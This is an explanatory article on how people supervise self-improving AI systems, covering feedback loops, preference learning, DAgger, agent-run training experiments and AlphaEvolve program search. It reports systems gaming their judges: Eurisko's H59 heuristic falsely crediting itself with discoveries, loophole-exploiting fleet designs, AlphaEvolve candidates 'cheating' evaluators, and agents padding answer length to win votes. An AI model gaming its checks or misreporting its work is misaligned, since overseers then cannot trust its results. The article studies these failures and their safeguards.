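# Human supervision of self-improving AI systems, and feedback loops in their data

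## What is a self-improving learning system, and where can people enter its loop?

A self-improving learning system is a computer system that produces attempts at a task, submits them to a judge, and learns from the ones it keeps. The attempts may be answers to questions, computer programs, scientific hypotheses or rules of thumb. The judge, or verifier, may be a person, a test or another program. The process is a feedback loop because what the system keeps in one round shapes what it produces in the next. Researchers were building such systems in the 1970s. Current examples include language models that train on their own text, and research agents, which are AI programs that propose and run experiments.

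Two recent surveys define self-improvement differently. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define it as a process that runs "without continuous human-in-the-loop supervision". People may set the system up, and helper models may do the scoring, but nobody annotates or corrects anything once the loop is running. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, count human guidance as one of four sources of feedback, alongside signals from the environment, judgements by AI models, and feedback mechanisms that themselves change with experience. The wider definition is more useful for discussing supervision, because the narrower one excludes any system that a person regularly corrects, and with it the question of what those corrections do.

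### The five steps

Liu and colleagues describe an improvement mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Treating storage as a separate step is useful because an error can remain stored long after the round that produced it. The loop then has five steps: generate, judge, select, retain and update.

Liu and colleagues list a method called STaR under self-training. In outline, a language model writes out its reasoning, a filter keeps some of it, and the model trains on what remains. In a simple version for arithmetic, the model receives a thousand problems and *generates* four worked solutions to each. A checking program *judges* them by comparing each final answer with an answer key. The system then *selects* from the correct solutions, perhaps taking one per problem so that easy problems do not crowd out hard ones. It *retains* the chosen solutions in a training file,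 either beside those of earlier rounds or in place of them. Finally, training *updates* the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that text resembling the file becomes more likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

Now suppose that one problem is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. The model strikes out the 6 on top and the 6 below and writes 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is wrong, since it would also turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A checker designed to check only final answers passes the solution, which is added to the file as a worked example of a false rule. Without any step failing, training then makes the model a little more likely to use that rule again.

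### Where the system keeps its history

The harm the digit trick does depends partly on where the system stores it. Liu and colleagues separate a model's weights from its "harness", the surrounding software that holds memory, skills and tools. The training set and the population of candidate programs are two other stores that matter for tracing errors.

Agent memory is the easiest of the four to read. It consists of text records of past tasks that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out work over many steps) looks up later, with no change to the model's weights. Anyone who opens the file can see a faulty note, such as "to reduce a fraction, strike out matching digits", and easily delete it. But the agent may since have stored an abstraction (a general rule or skill that it inferred from several past attempts), which can remain after the note behind it is deleted.

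A person can read every entry in a training set, too, but there may be millions. The 16/64 solution has a correct answer, so a search for wrong answers will not find it. Deleting the entry is easy, but someone must separately retrain or correct any model that has already learned from it.

Some systems keep a population of candidate programs and make new ones by altering or combining those that score well. Because programs can be run, a single test on 12/24 exposes the trick, provided somebody thinks to try it. By then, dozens of descendants may have inherited the faulty routine. Undoing this means tracing the ancestry, which is possible only if the system recorded which program came from which.

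The trick is hardest to remove when it is in the model's weights. Training spreads what the model learns across a very large number of values, so there is no single line that a person could delete. Tests can show that the model cancels digits, but not which weights make it do so. The developers can return to a copy saved before the mistake, but they lose everything the model has learned since. They can retrain without the bad examples, which may be expensive, or train against the trick and hope that their tests cover the cases where it survives.

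### What a person can supply

People can act on such a loop at any step, and they supply different things at each. The table uses the arithmetic model as an example.

| What the person supplies | Where it enters | In the arithmetic case |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Before the first round; it also fixes what the judge should measure | "Reduce fractions by valid working" instead of "get the right answer" |
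| Labels | Judge | A teacher marks each solution right or wrong |
| Comparisons | Judge | A teacher picks the better of two solutions; a reward model learns to predict such choices and scores the rest |
| A filter | Select and retain | A teacher throws out right answers with bad working |
| A direction of search | Generate | A teacher asks for more attempts at fractions and fewer at long division |
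| Approval | Between retain and update | An engineer inspects the training file before training begins |
| A stop | Any step, most often between rounds | Someone halts the loop when scores on fresh problems fall |

These inputs differ in reach, from a label, which decides whether one solution is kept, to a change of goal, which alters the standard for all of them. A filter can remove the digit trick, but it cannot supply a better method if the model never wrote one. For that, a person has to intervene in the generating step. A person who approves a file with a million rows has in practice checked only a sample. People's own mistakes also enter by these routes. A teacher who prefers short answers and reads quickly may come to favor the digit trick over a longer solution that actually works through the problem.

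### Positive and negative feedback

Engineers use "positive" and "negative" to describe the direction of a feedback effect, not whether it is good or bad. Negative feedback counteracts a deviation, as when a thermostat turns off the heating because a room is too warm. Positive feedback increases a deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds into a howl.

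A little algebra shows which kind the arithmetic model has. Let *p* be the share of its solutions that use the digit trick. Suppose the judge passes a fraction *b* of those solutions and a fraction *a* of the sound ones, and suppose that after training the model produces the two kinds in the proportions in which they passed. The new share is then

*p*′ = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

The odds of the trick, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply by *b*/*a* in every round. If the answer key passes 5% of the trick solutions and 90% of the sound ones, a trick that starts at 10% of the output falls to about 0.6% after one round, which is negative feedback. If the answer key is replaced by a hurried reader who likes brevity and passes 75% of the trick solutions and 60% of the sound ones, the odds grow by a quarter each round, and a trick that starts at 1% makes up most of the output after 21 rounds. If the pass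 rates are equal, the trick's share doesn't change.

Real training does not copy proportions this faithfully, and chance shifts the share when samples are small. Still, a stricter judge does not necessarily slow the trick's spread. A reader who halves both pass rates leaves *b*/*a* unchanged, so the trick spreads as fast as before. Good methods also spread through the loop by positive feedback, so a designer cannot simply remove it. When deviations build up from round to round, one possible result is model collapse, in which a model that trains repeatedly on its own or its predecessors' output loses accuracy or variety.

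### AM and Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat encountered most of this decades before language models. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) arranges kinds of learning by the "degree of human guidance or forethought" in them, from rote memorization to independent discovery. Lenat had built the program AM, the Automated Mathematician, in 1976 as an experiment in independent discovery.

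AM started from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It represented each mathematical concept as a small piece of Lisp code, altered or combined these pieces, looked for examples of the result, and rated how interesting the result was. When some but not all examples of one concept also belonged to another, one heuristic defined the overlap as a new concept. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) recounts that AM applied this heuristic to factorizations. Some factorizations were pairs, and the numbers with such factorizations turned out to be the primes.

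The list of discoveries may overstate how much AM did by itself. The program produced a class of lists in which every element was the same token. Lenat named that class "Numbers", and Haase argues that the name supplied a connection to the idea of number that AM's own data lacked. The routine that produced the class ran only once, because it could not work on its own output. Haase concluded from this that a discovery program halts unless it can use its new concepts to make further ones, a requirement he called closure. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Lenat himself came to think that AM owed much to a natural fit between Lisp and mathematics, in which small changes to short code often happen to yield a meaningful concept. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, wrote that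 AM was ultimately limited by its apparent inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

Eurisko, the successor, was meant to remove that limit. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so that heuristics could examine and rewrite one another. Each entry carried a record of the person or rule that created it and a score called Worth, from 0 to 1000, for how useful it had been so far. The score took into account how much computing time the entry had wasted and how many of the changes made to it had proved useful.

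Eurisko's best-known task was a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet within a fixed budget under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat set the goal, typed in 146 concepts, supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, and chose the topic by pointing at it with a cursor. Eurisko then carried out the five steps. It generated variants of a fleet and judged them in simulated battles that took 2 to 30 minutes. It framed rules that would have favored the winner, checked them against its records of earlier battles, and, if several survived, built new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others. It kept the rules that passed these tests, and they constrained the next round of variants.

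The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small missile weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981, and a quite different design won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game and very little about naval warfare. One loophole was that a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so he could count this as success, but the same search with the same judge would have misled him if he had wanted advice for a real navy.

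Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time on this task, and about every twelve hours, usually in the morning after an overnight run, Lenat reviewed the results. He removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". At that rate he would have stepped in roughly a hundred times. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognized the significance of most of them, while he recognized the significance of the rest and caught errors that Eurisko would have corrected only after wasting a great deal of time. The 60/40 split is his own estimate, and he reports no run without his intervention to check it against.

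Eurisko could correct some mistakes on its own. It once loosened the conditions of H12, a heuristic with a good record, by changing an AND to an OR. The new version met the conditions for potential relevance much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed while it recorded their performance, and eventually kept one rule and a variant of another. This negative feedback worked because the records measured what had gone wrong.

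H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, earned its high rating by falsifying the record of discoveries. Its Worth soon reached 999, close to the maximum, but Lenat and his colleagues could not work out what it was doing so well. They watched it run and found that whenever a new conjecture with a high score appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The false credit probably also gave H59 more chances to run, because Eurisko gave priority to rules with higher Worth, other things being equal. Deleting H59 would not have stopped later heuristics from doing the same, and heuristics could have rewritten an ordinary safeguard because they had full access to Eurisko's code. Lenat therefore added a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

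He had looked closely at H59 because its score was so high. He might never have noticed a rule whose score included a little undeserved credit and settled at 600. Should a person, the system's own scores, or a test that the system cannot alter determine what such a system keeps? How often should a person check, when the program may run for months or produce more in an hour than anyone can read in a day? And what happens to a bad entry that scores well, once later entries depend on it?

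## How does human feedback change what a system learns?

Lenat could reward or delete Eurisko's rules by hand because an overnight run produced no more than he could read in a morning. A language model may write millions of answers during training, far more than people can read. Developers therefore usually have people judge a sample, then train a reward model on those judgments to score the rest. The reward model then rewards whatever those people liked, for good or bad reasons, in answers that nobody checked.

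### From a vote to a reward

People usually give feedback by comparing two answers to the same question. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that people compare two things more easily and reliably than they score one thing on its own. Two teachers may disagree about whether an explanation deserves 6 or 8 out of 10 but still agree that it is better than another one.

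To turn votes into numbers, developers typically use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)).

With equal scores, each side is expected to get 50% of the votes. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the expected shares, so a score means something only in relation to other scores. Chess federations and chatbot rankings scale the scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the higher-scoring side is expected to get 64% of the votes with a 100-point lead and 76% with a 200-point lead.

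The arithmetic model can reduce 16/64 either by striking out the sixes in one line or by a valid method in five lines. If 100 hurried readers compare the two solutions and 64 choose the short one, the best-fitting gap is ln(64/36), or about 0.58, in favor of the false method, which is 100 points on the stretched scale.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for learning from such votes. Developers first train the reward model, a network that scores an answer to a given question, by adjusting it to make the recorded votes as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose the network currently gives the short solution 1.2 and the long one 0.6, which predicts a 65% chance that the short one wins. If the next reader chooses the short solution, training moves the scores a little further apart. If the reader chooses the long one, training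 moves them together almost twice as strongly, because that vote was less expected. The votes don't include the readers' reasons, so if short answers keep winning, the network will tend to score short answers higher, whether the readers valued brevity or were merely tired.

Developers then train the language model itself to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. The quantity they maximize is

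average reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Here it is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The number λ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting version, because the reward model learned from votes on a limited range of answers and its scores outside that range are guesses. The penalty is not always enough. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against several automated judges, using a method that also discourages movement away from the starting model. Models trained against the weakest judge often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions,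 while their accuracy on standard tests could fall by over ten points.

How much a preference changes behavior depends heavily on λ. In the ideal solution to the formula above, training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(gap/λ). Suppose the arithmetic model starts with the digit trick in 10% of its solutions and sound working in the rest, and the reward gap is the 0.58 that the hurried readers produced. With λ = 1, the trick's share rises to about 16%. With λ = 0.25 it reaches 53%, and with λ = 0.1 it reaches 97%, so the model almost always uses a trick that 64 readers in 100 preferred. If developers start another round from the new model, the odds multiply again, much as they did with the pass rates of a biased judge.

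Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. Reward models are also used outside training. Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models, trains a reward model on their votes and uses it to rank newly launched models in under an hour. It labels these *AutoEval scores* as automatic and updates them once enough people have voted.

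### Labels on the learner's own mistakes

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those people judged, and training changes the answers a system gives. The problem is worse for a system that acts over many steps, since each action affects the situation it faces next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the classic analysis from robotics, studies programs that learn by copying an expert.

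When a program has learned to copy the expert, a single mistake can take it into a situation the expert never got into. It has no examples to follow there, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, so an early mistake in a task of *T* steps can lead to nearly *T* mistakes. If the program's error rate is ε in the situations that the expert gets into, the bound on its expected number of mistakes is *T*²ε. It would be *T*ε if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound is ten mistakes instead of a tenth of one.

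In the first round of their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the expert performs the task and the program learns from the record. In each later round, the program performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reached. The program then trains on these labels and all the earlier ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of mistakes now grows roughly in proportion to *T*. One assumption is that the expert could recover from the program's errors within a few steps. If a single wrong move ruins the rest of the task no matter who takes over, the guarantee may be no better than before.

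Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which karts can fall off a track floating in space. A person supplied the correct steering. Adding more laps driven by the expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained only on its play often got stuck right against one. DAgger fixed this, but in the early rounds the stuck learner may have filled the data with near-copies of the same scene, a side effect that matters for any system that keeps its own history. Letting the expert take some of the early actions raised the average distance per stage slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030.

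Current work on language models keeps this principle but mostly replaces the human expert. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text or acts, and a stronger teacher model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) the student produced. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the idea to Ross and colleagues, and *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) names MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models trained partly this way. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a search system to find documents over several steps. The researchers already know which documents answer each question, so they can mark the right next step without extra labeling, even after the system has fetched a wrong document.

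How much language models need this is less clear than the theory suggests. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for a student trained on a teacher's text, but as a worst case. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on teacher-written examples recovered the teachers' abilities about as well as training on the student's own attempts. It also cites comparable results where student and teacher came from the same base model, in which case the student probably strays less to begin with. Recovery from errors also seems possible. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, the teacher took over late in a task, at the points where an untrained student disagreed with it most. The teacher could still complete the task, and it did better than the student from the same points in every environment.

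Human comparisons go out of date as a model changes. Votes on last month's short answers provide little information about the long answers the model writes after training. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers of assistants have therefore collected new comparisons as behavior changed, and a method called PEBBLE rescores stored attempts whenever its reward model changes.

Feedback on the learner's own attempts can also be given in words. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a student model attempted mathematics problems. Whenever a checker found the answer wrong, a teacher model commented and the student tried again. The teacher could be the same model as the student because it could also see the solution, and it revealed the answer in fewer than 1% of cases. After this training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash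 came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test, and the skill of using comments carried over to coding and puzzles. The result shows that a student can learn to use explanations, but the comments came from a model with an answer key, so it doesn't show how good people's explanations would be.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

DAgger requires a label for every situation the learner encounters. Human labeling is expensive, and many of those labels would only confirm what the system already predicts. In active learning, the system selects the cases where a label should help most. When the labels are comparisons, a simple rule is to ask people about pairs whose winner is hard to predict. A vote that the model rates 50–50 provides one bit of information, while a vote it predicts with 95% confidence provides less than a third of a bit on average.

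The simple rule doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons for a prediction of 50%. The reward model may have too little data on such answers, in which case a few votes would improve it a lot. Or people may be evenly divided, in which case more votes would mostly repeat the division. Melikidze and colleagues separate the two cases by training several small networks side by side and measuring how much their scores differ. More data should help where the scores differ. Their system gathers candidate answers from 30 different language models, estimates a score and an uncertainty for each, chooses one pair per question, obtains a label, and retrains before the next batch.

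The selection rules that worked best in the experiments chose pairs in which one answer was probably, but not certainly, much better than the other, rather than the most uncertain pair. These rules let the system match or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labeled data.

Oh and colleagues found almost no such benefit when they compared an uncertainty-based rule for choosing pairs with random choice, training models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule brought no consistent gain in win rate and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Its one clear advantage was stability. One small model lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but kept it with pairs the rule selected.

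The two results may be compatible. Melikidze and colleagues chose among the answers of 30 models, some far better than others, so a poor choice could waste a label. Oh and colleagues chose among one model's own current answers, the same cases that DAgger would have shown the expert, and they suggest that this is why random pairs did so well. Both groups used automated judges, so neither measured how much of a specialist's time active selection would save. Developers have so far adopted feedback on the learner's own attempts more widely than active selection. Melikidze and colleagues note that the pipelines behind open models such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 used the same fixed rule to choose pairs for every question.

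### RSI Arena: ten agents and their users' votes

An experiment from the autumn of 2026 combined these methods and let AI agents, instead of human engineers, decide what to do with the votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models to each train another model. All started from the same base, an NVIDIA model with about 30 billion parameters that could continue text but had never learned to end an answer. In Stage 1, each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train such models) and $300 for its own model calls. Two agents joined about two days late. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the version to submit. People ran the computing cluster and stepped in once, to limit memory use when some jobs were blocking others.

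Huang and colleagues scored the results on 20 benchmarks and in a blind arena, which ran at a conference and online. Visitors asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted. The reference model was NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model and run without its extended reasoning. After the researchers removed votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read the answers, 1,291 remained. Over time, the arena increasingly paired models with similar ratings, a modest use of active learning.

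All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and the reference on 12 benchmarks. Once the raters adjusted for style, it was level with the reference in the votes. More computing did not bring better ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, but people preferred its model to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000.

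In Stage 2, each agent received the records of its own model's 213 to 276 comparisons, each with the question, both answers and the vote. It also received three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150. The accompanying notes did not mention any patterns in the votes. A second arena then rated the ten new models against the same reference. In the table, the gap is each model's adjusted rating minus the reference's. Harmful compliance is the score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests (lower is safer).

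| Agent | Use of its votes in training | Median answer (tokens) | Gap to reference | Change | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Copied preferred answers | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +172 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | Copied preferred answers | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +98 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | +68 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Copied preferred answers | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | +60 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
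| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference pairs | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | +45 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Preference pairs | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | +10 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Copied preferred answers | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | +9 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Wrote corrected answers | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +6 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Preference pairs | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | −13 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preference pairs | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | −14 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

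Eight of the ten narrowed the gap, and the median gain was 28 points, enough to raise a model's share of the votes from 50% to about 54%. Benchmark scores barely changed, with a median change of 2% of the distance from base to reference, and models that gained with voters were no more likely to gain on benchmarks.

The figure of eight in ten is uncertain because all ten gaps depend on the same reference rating. The reference joined the first arena only on its third day, and the 95% interval for its rating there runs from 990 to 1,200. If that rating was 30 points too high, the true gains are all about 30 points smaller, and only five of the ten agents improved. The DeepSeek-trained model's rise, from last place among the ten to third, is too large for such an error to explain.

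### What the votes taught

In the first arena, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than about seven times as long as the other. At least one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its instructions and training answers to produce longer replies. Another agent used a reward model to choose among versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model agreed with the votes about as well as a simple count of length did.

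The DeepSeek-trained model shows the largest effect. In Stage 1 its median answer was 61 tokens long, and voters ranked it last. Its agent then trained it on the winning answers from its comparisons, repeating each 60 times among other data, and the median answer grew to 508 tokens. Length does not explain all the results, however. The Step-trained model gained 98 points with answers as long as before. The Astra-trained model kept its rank although its answers became two-fifths shorter, and the Kimi-trained model fell in the ranking although its answers became longer.

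Huang and colleagues tried to remove the influence of style by adding differences in length and in the number of headings, list items and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry formula, alongside the difference in rating. The length difference between answers of *a* and *b* tokens is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), rescaled by how much this quantity usually varies. The votes determine the weight of each feature, so when a long, heavily formatted answer wins, the fit attributes part of the win to style and the rest to the model. The adjusted rating estimates how two models would fare if their answers looked alike. In the second arena, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would be expected to get about 60% of the votes if the models were otherwise equal. In the first arena the figure was 54%, with an uncertainty range that includes the possibility of no effect.

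The DeepSeek-trained model gained 305 points on the reference without the adjustment and 172 with it, so by this fit style accounts for well over a third of the gain. However, the fit does not separate padding from useful detail. A one-line reply to a request for advice probably loses because it leaves things out, and a fuller reply is both longer and better. The adjustment may therefore remove some real improvement, and the remaining gain may still partly reflect a preference for length that four simple counts do not capture.

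### Did the votes cause the gains?

Every agent received the extra three days, computing and human votes together, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons "do not isolate the effect of human feedback". The records also contained the other models' answers. An agent that trained on preferred answers was often training its model to copy a rival that had beaten it, which might have helped even if the votes had carried no other information.

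MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the closest to a control because it did not train on its votes. It used its model's own answers to public questions and mathematics problems instead, and the model still gained 68 points, more than twice the median. A gain of that size evidently does not require training on votes, although this was a single run and the agent may have read the vote records in its workspace and used them in its plans. The three models with the lowest ratings in Stage 1 all gained at least 60 points. This could be because they had the most obvious faults to repair, or because bad luck had lowered their first ratings.

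The experiment is evidence that agents given more time, more computing and a few hundred comparisons could produce models that people liked better, most clearly where the earlier model had been weak. For the DeepSeek-trained model, the votes are a plausible cause, since the agent trained heavily on winning answers and the model came to write more like them. But an agent with three extra days might have noticed without the votes that its model's replies were too short. To test whether the votes made the difference, researchers could start two copies of each agent from the same Stage 1 model, give one the real votes and the other the same records with the votes shuffled, and rate both results in the same arena. Repeating the runs would show how much the outcomes vary by chance.

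The same caution applies to harmful compliance. The MiniMax-trained model's score for it rose from 2.6 to 24.5 while its standing with voters improved, but the votes cannot have caused the rise as training data, because the model's agent did not train on them. Further training on ordinary chat and mathematics may have made the model less likely to refuse, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. Over the same three days, the scores of the DeepSeek-, Gemini- and Muse-trained models improved. The agents' instructions asked for the strongest possible model and warned against cheating, but did not mention safety.

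## How do people steer a system that generates its own hypotheses?

The voters in RSI Arena judged finished answers, but a system that searches for new algorithms or mathematical objects can write tens of thousands of candidate programs in a few days, and nobody reads most of them. People can steer the system by deciding how it scores candidates or by influencing which ideas it tries.

### How an evolutionary program search works

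AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, is a prominent system of this kind. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), critical parts of Google's infrastructure now run algorithms that the system optimized. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The system stores a population of programs. In each round it picks some of the better ones as parents, and a language model edits their code to make new versions. A program called the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the higher scorers become parents in later rounds. The search improves the stored programs without training the language model.

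In mathematics, each program is usually a method of searching for the answer rather than the answer itself. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it receives the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Georgiev and colleagues tried this with AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them and equaled it in 36.

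The user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program, and the evaluator (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The starting program can be naive, and advice goes into the problem statement. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, a protection like the one Lenat added to Eurisko after a rule falsified its own record. Newer designs give the model more freedom but keep this protection. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), agents can run their own experiments in a second file, but only the candidate program receives a formal score.

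### Why most of the steering happens in the score

A person might look at a few dozen candidate programs, while the evaluator assesses all of them. Changing the evaluator therefore changes which programs are kept in every later round.

Georgiev and colleagues asked, for example, whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart. The researchers scored each arrangement by adding up (2 − distance)² over all pairs, a sum that reaches zero only when every pair touches. Unlike a simple count of touching pairs, this sum shows when the search is getting closer. If three pairs of axes are 2.1 apart and a new program brings them to 2.05, the count doesn't change, but their contribution to the sum falls from 0.03 to 0.0075. AlphaEvolve brought the sum down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours for seven cylinders, but could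 not get below 0.003 for eight.

An evaluator also has to rule out false solutions. Rounding errors can make nearly parallel cylinders pass as a solution, so the researchers checked that all contacts lay inside a cube with sides of 100.

Closing such loopholes can take up most of a project. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes about eleven AlphaEvolve experiments, each lasting three hours to two days. Bérczi, a geometer, wanted a formula whose value falls as a procedure smooths out the singular points of a geometric shape, because such a formula can show that the procedure eventually ends. In the first few runs, candidates exploited a count of the pieces the procedure had added so far. That count works as a clock, so a formula that uses it can fall steadily without measuring anything about the shape. Bérczi restricted the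 inputs and tested that identical inputs gave identical outputs.

Most of Bérczi's time went into revising the test cases, the inputs and the penalties. Whenever a formula passed too easily, Bérczi added harder cases. One formula passed all 71 test cases, but a conjecture based on it had a counterexample. Bérczi enlarged the test set to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and the search found a new formula that passed them all. Passing every case does not prove a formula, and Bérczi offers the resulting general statements as conjectures.

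People can also steer the system with advice, which changes what the language model proposes. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of *q*² points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. When the researchers reran the experiment and added only that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, AlphaEvolve made immediate progress and eventually found several sets that did so.

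Another problem is to mark as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but could not find such an arrangement in months of attempts. Georgiev and colleagues advised AlphaEvolve to look for near-fourfold symmetry, axes slightly off center, and points close to the edge, and it found an arrangement of 112 points after a few days. They also write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, although this is their impression from many runs, not a controlled comparison.

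### Goals that change as results come in

Few users write the right evaluator on the first attempt. Bäuerle and colleagues studied how eleven mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe developed the right one. Over three months, the mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and designed the interface, interviewed the mathematicians after three to four weeks and analyzed their messages and experiment records.

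Users often discovered what they needed to ask for only by watching what the system did with an earlier request. This was the main pattern, which the researchers call *intentmaking*. One participant working on a matrix problem began with short runs, changing the setup after each, and only later moved on to runs of several days.

In one exchange, a participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in a higher dimension) as possible. The search had stalled because solutions that came close earned no credit. The participant suggested rewarding solutions that sliced most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." A member of the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a high penalty for missed edges. The new score let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still ranking complete ones highest, without changing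 what the participant wanted to find.

Scores also rose for reasons unrelated to mathematics. One candidate defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Other scores crept up by chance or through rounding errors. Another participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The interface included a cheap trial run and an AI critic that looked for known tricks, but cheating remained common in the long runs.

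The mathematicians caught the problem mostly by looking at the shape of the score curve, at drawings, and at the objects the programs had built. They seldom caught it by reading code, since a program could be more than a thousand lines long. An expert can see that something is wrong with a supposed packing of spheres even if the evaluator does not detect it.

The study shows how these experts worked, but not how much their revisions improved the results. Nobody ran the same problems without revisions, and participants could ask the developers for help at any time. Several participants did publish papers on what they found.

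### Redirecting a search while it runs

The mathematicians often stopped an experiment and started a modified one. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, built a tool for changing course without a restart. It draws the population as a tree and uses a language model to explain what each program tries to do. An expert can then use four controls:

- *Suggest* picks a program as the next parent and adds written advice for the edit.
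- *Merge* combines two programs.
- *Ban* stops a program from becoming a parent again.
- The pace control lets the search run freely, pause between rounds, or produce one program at a time.

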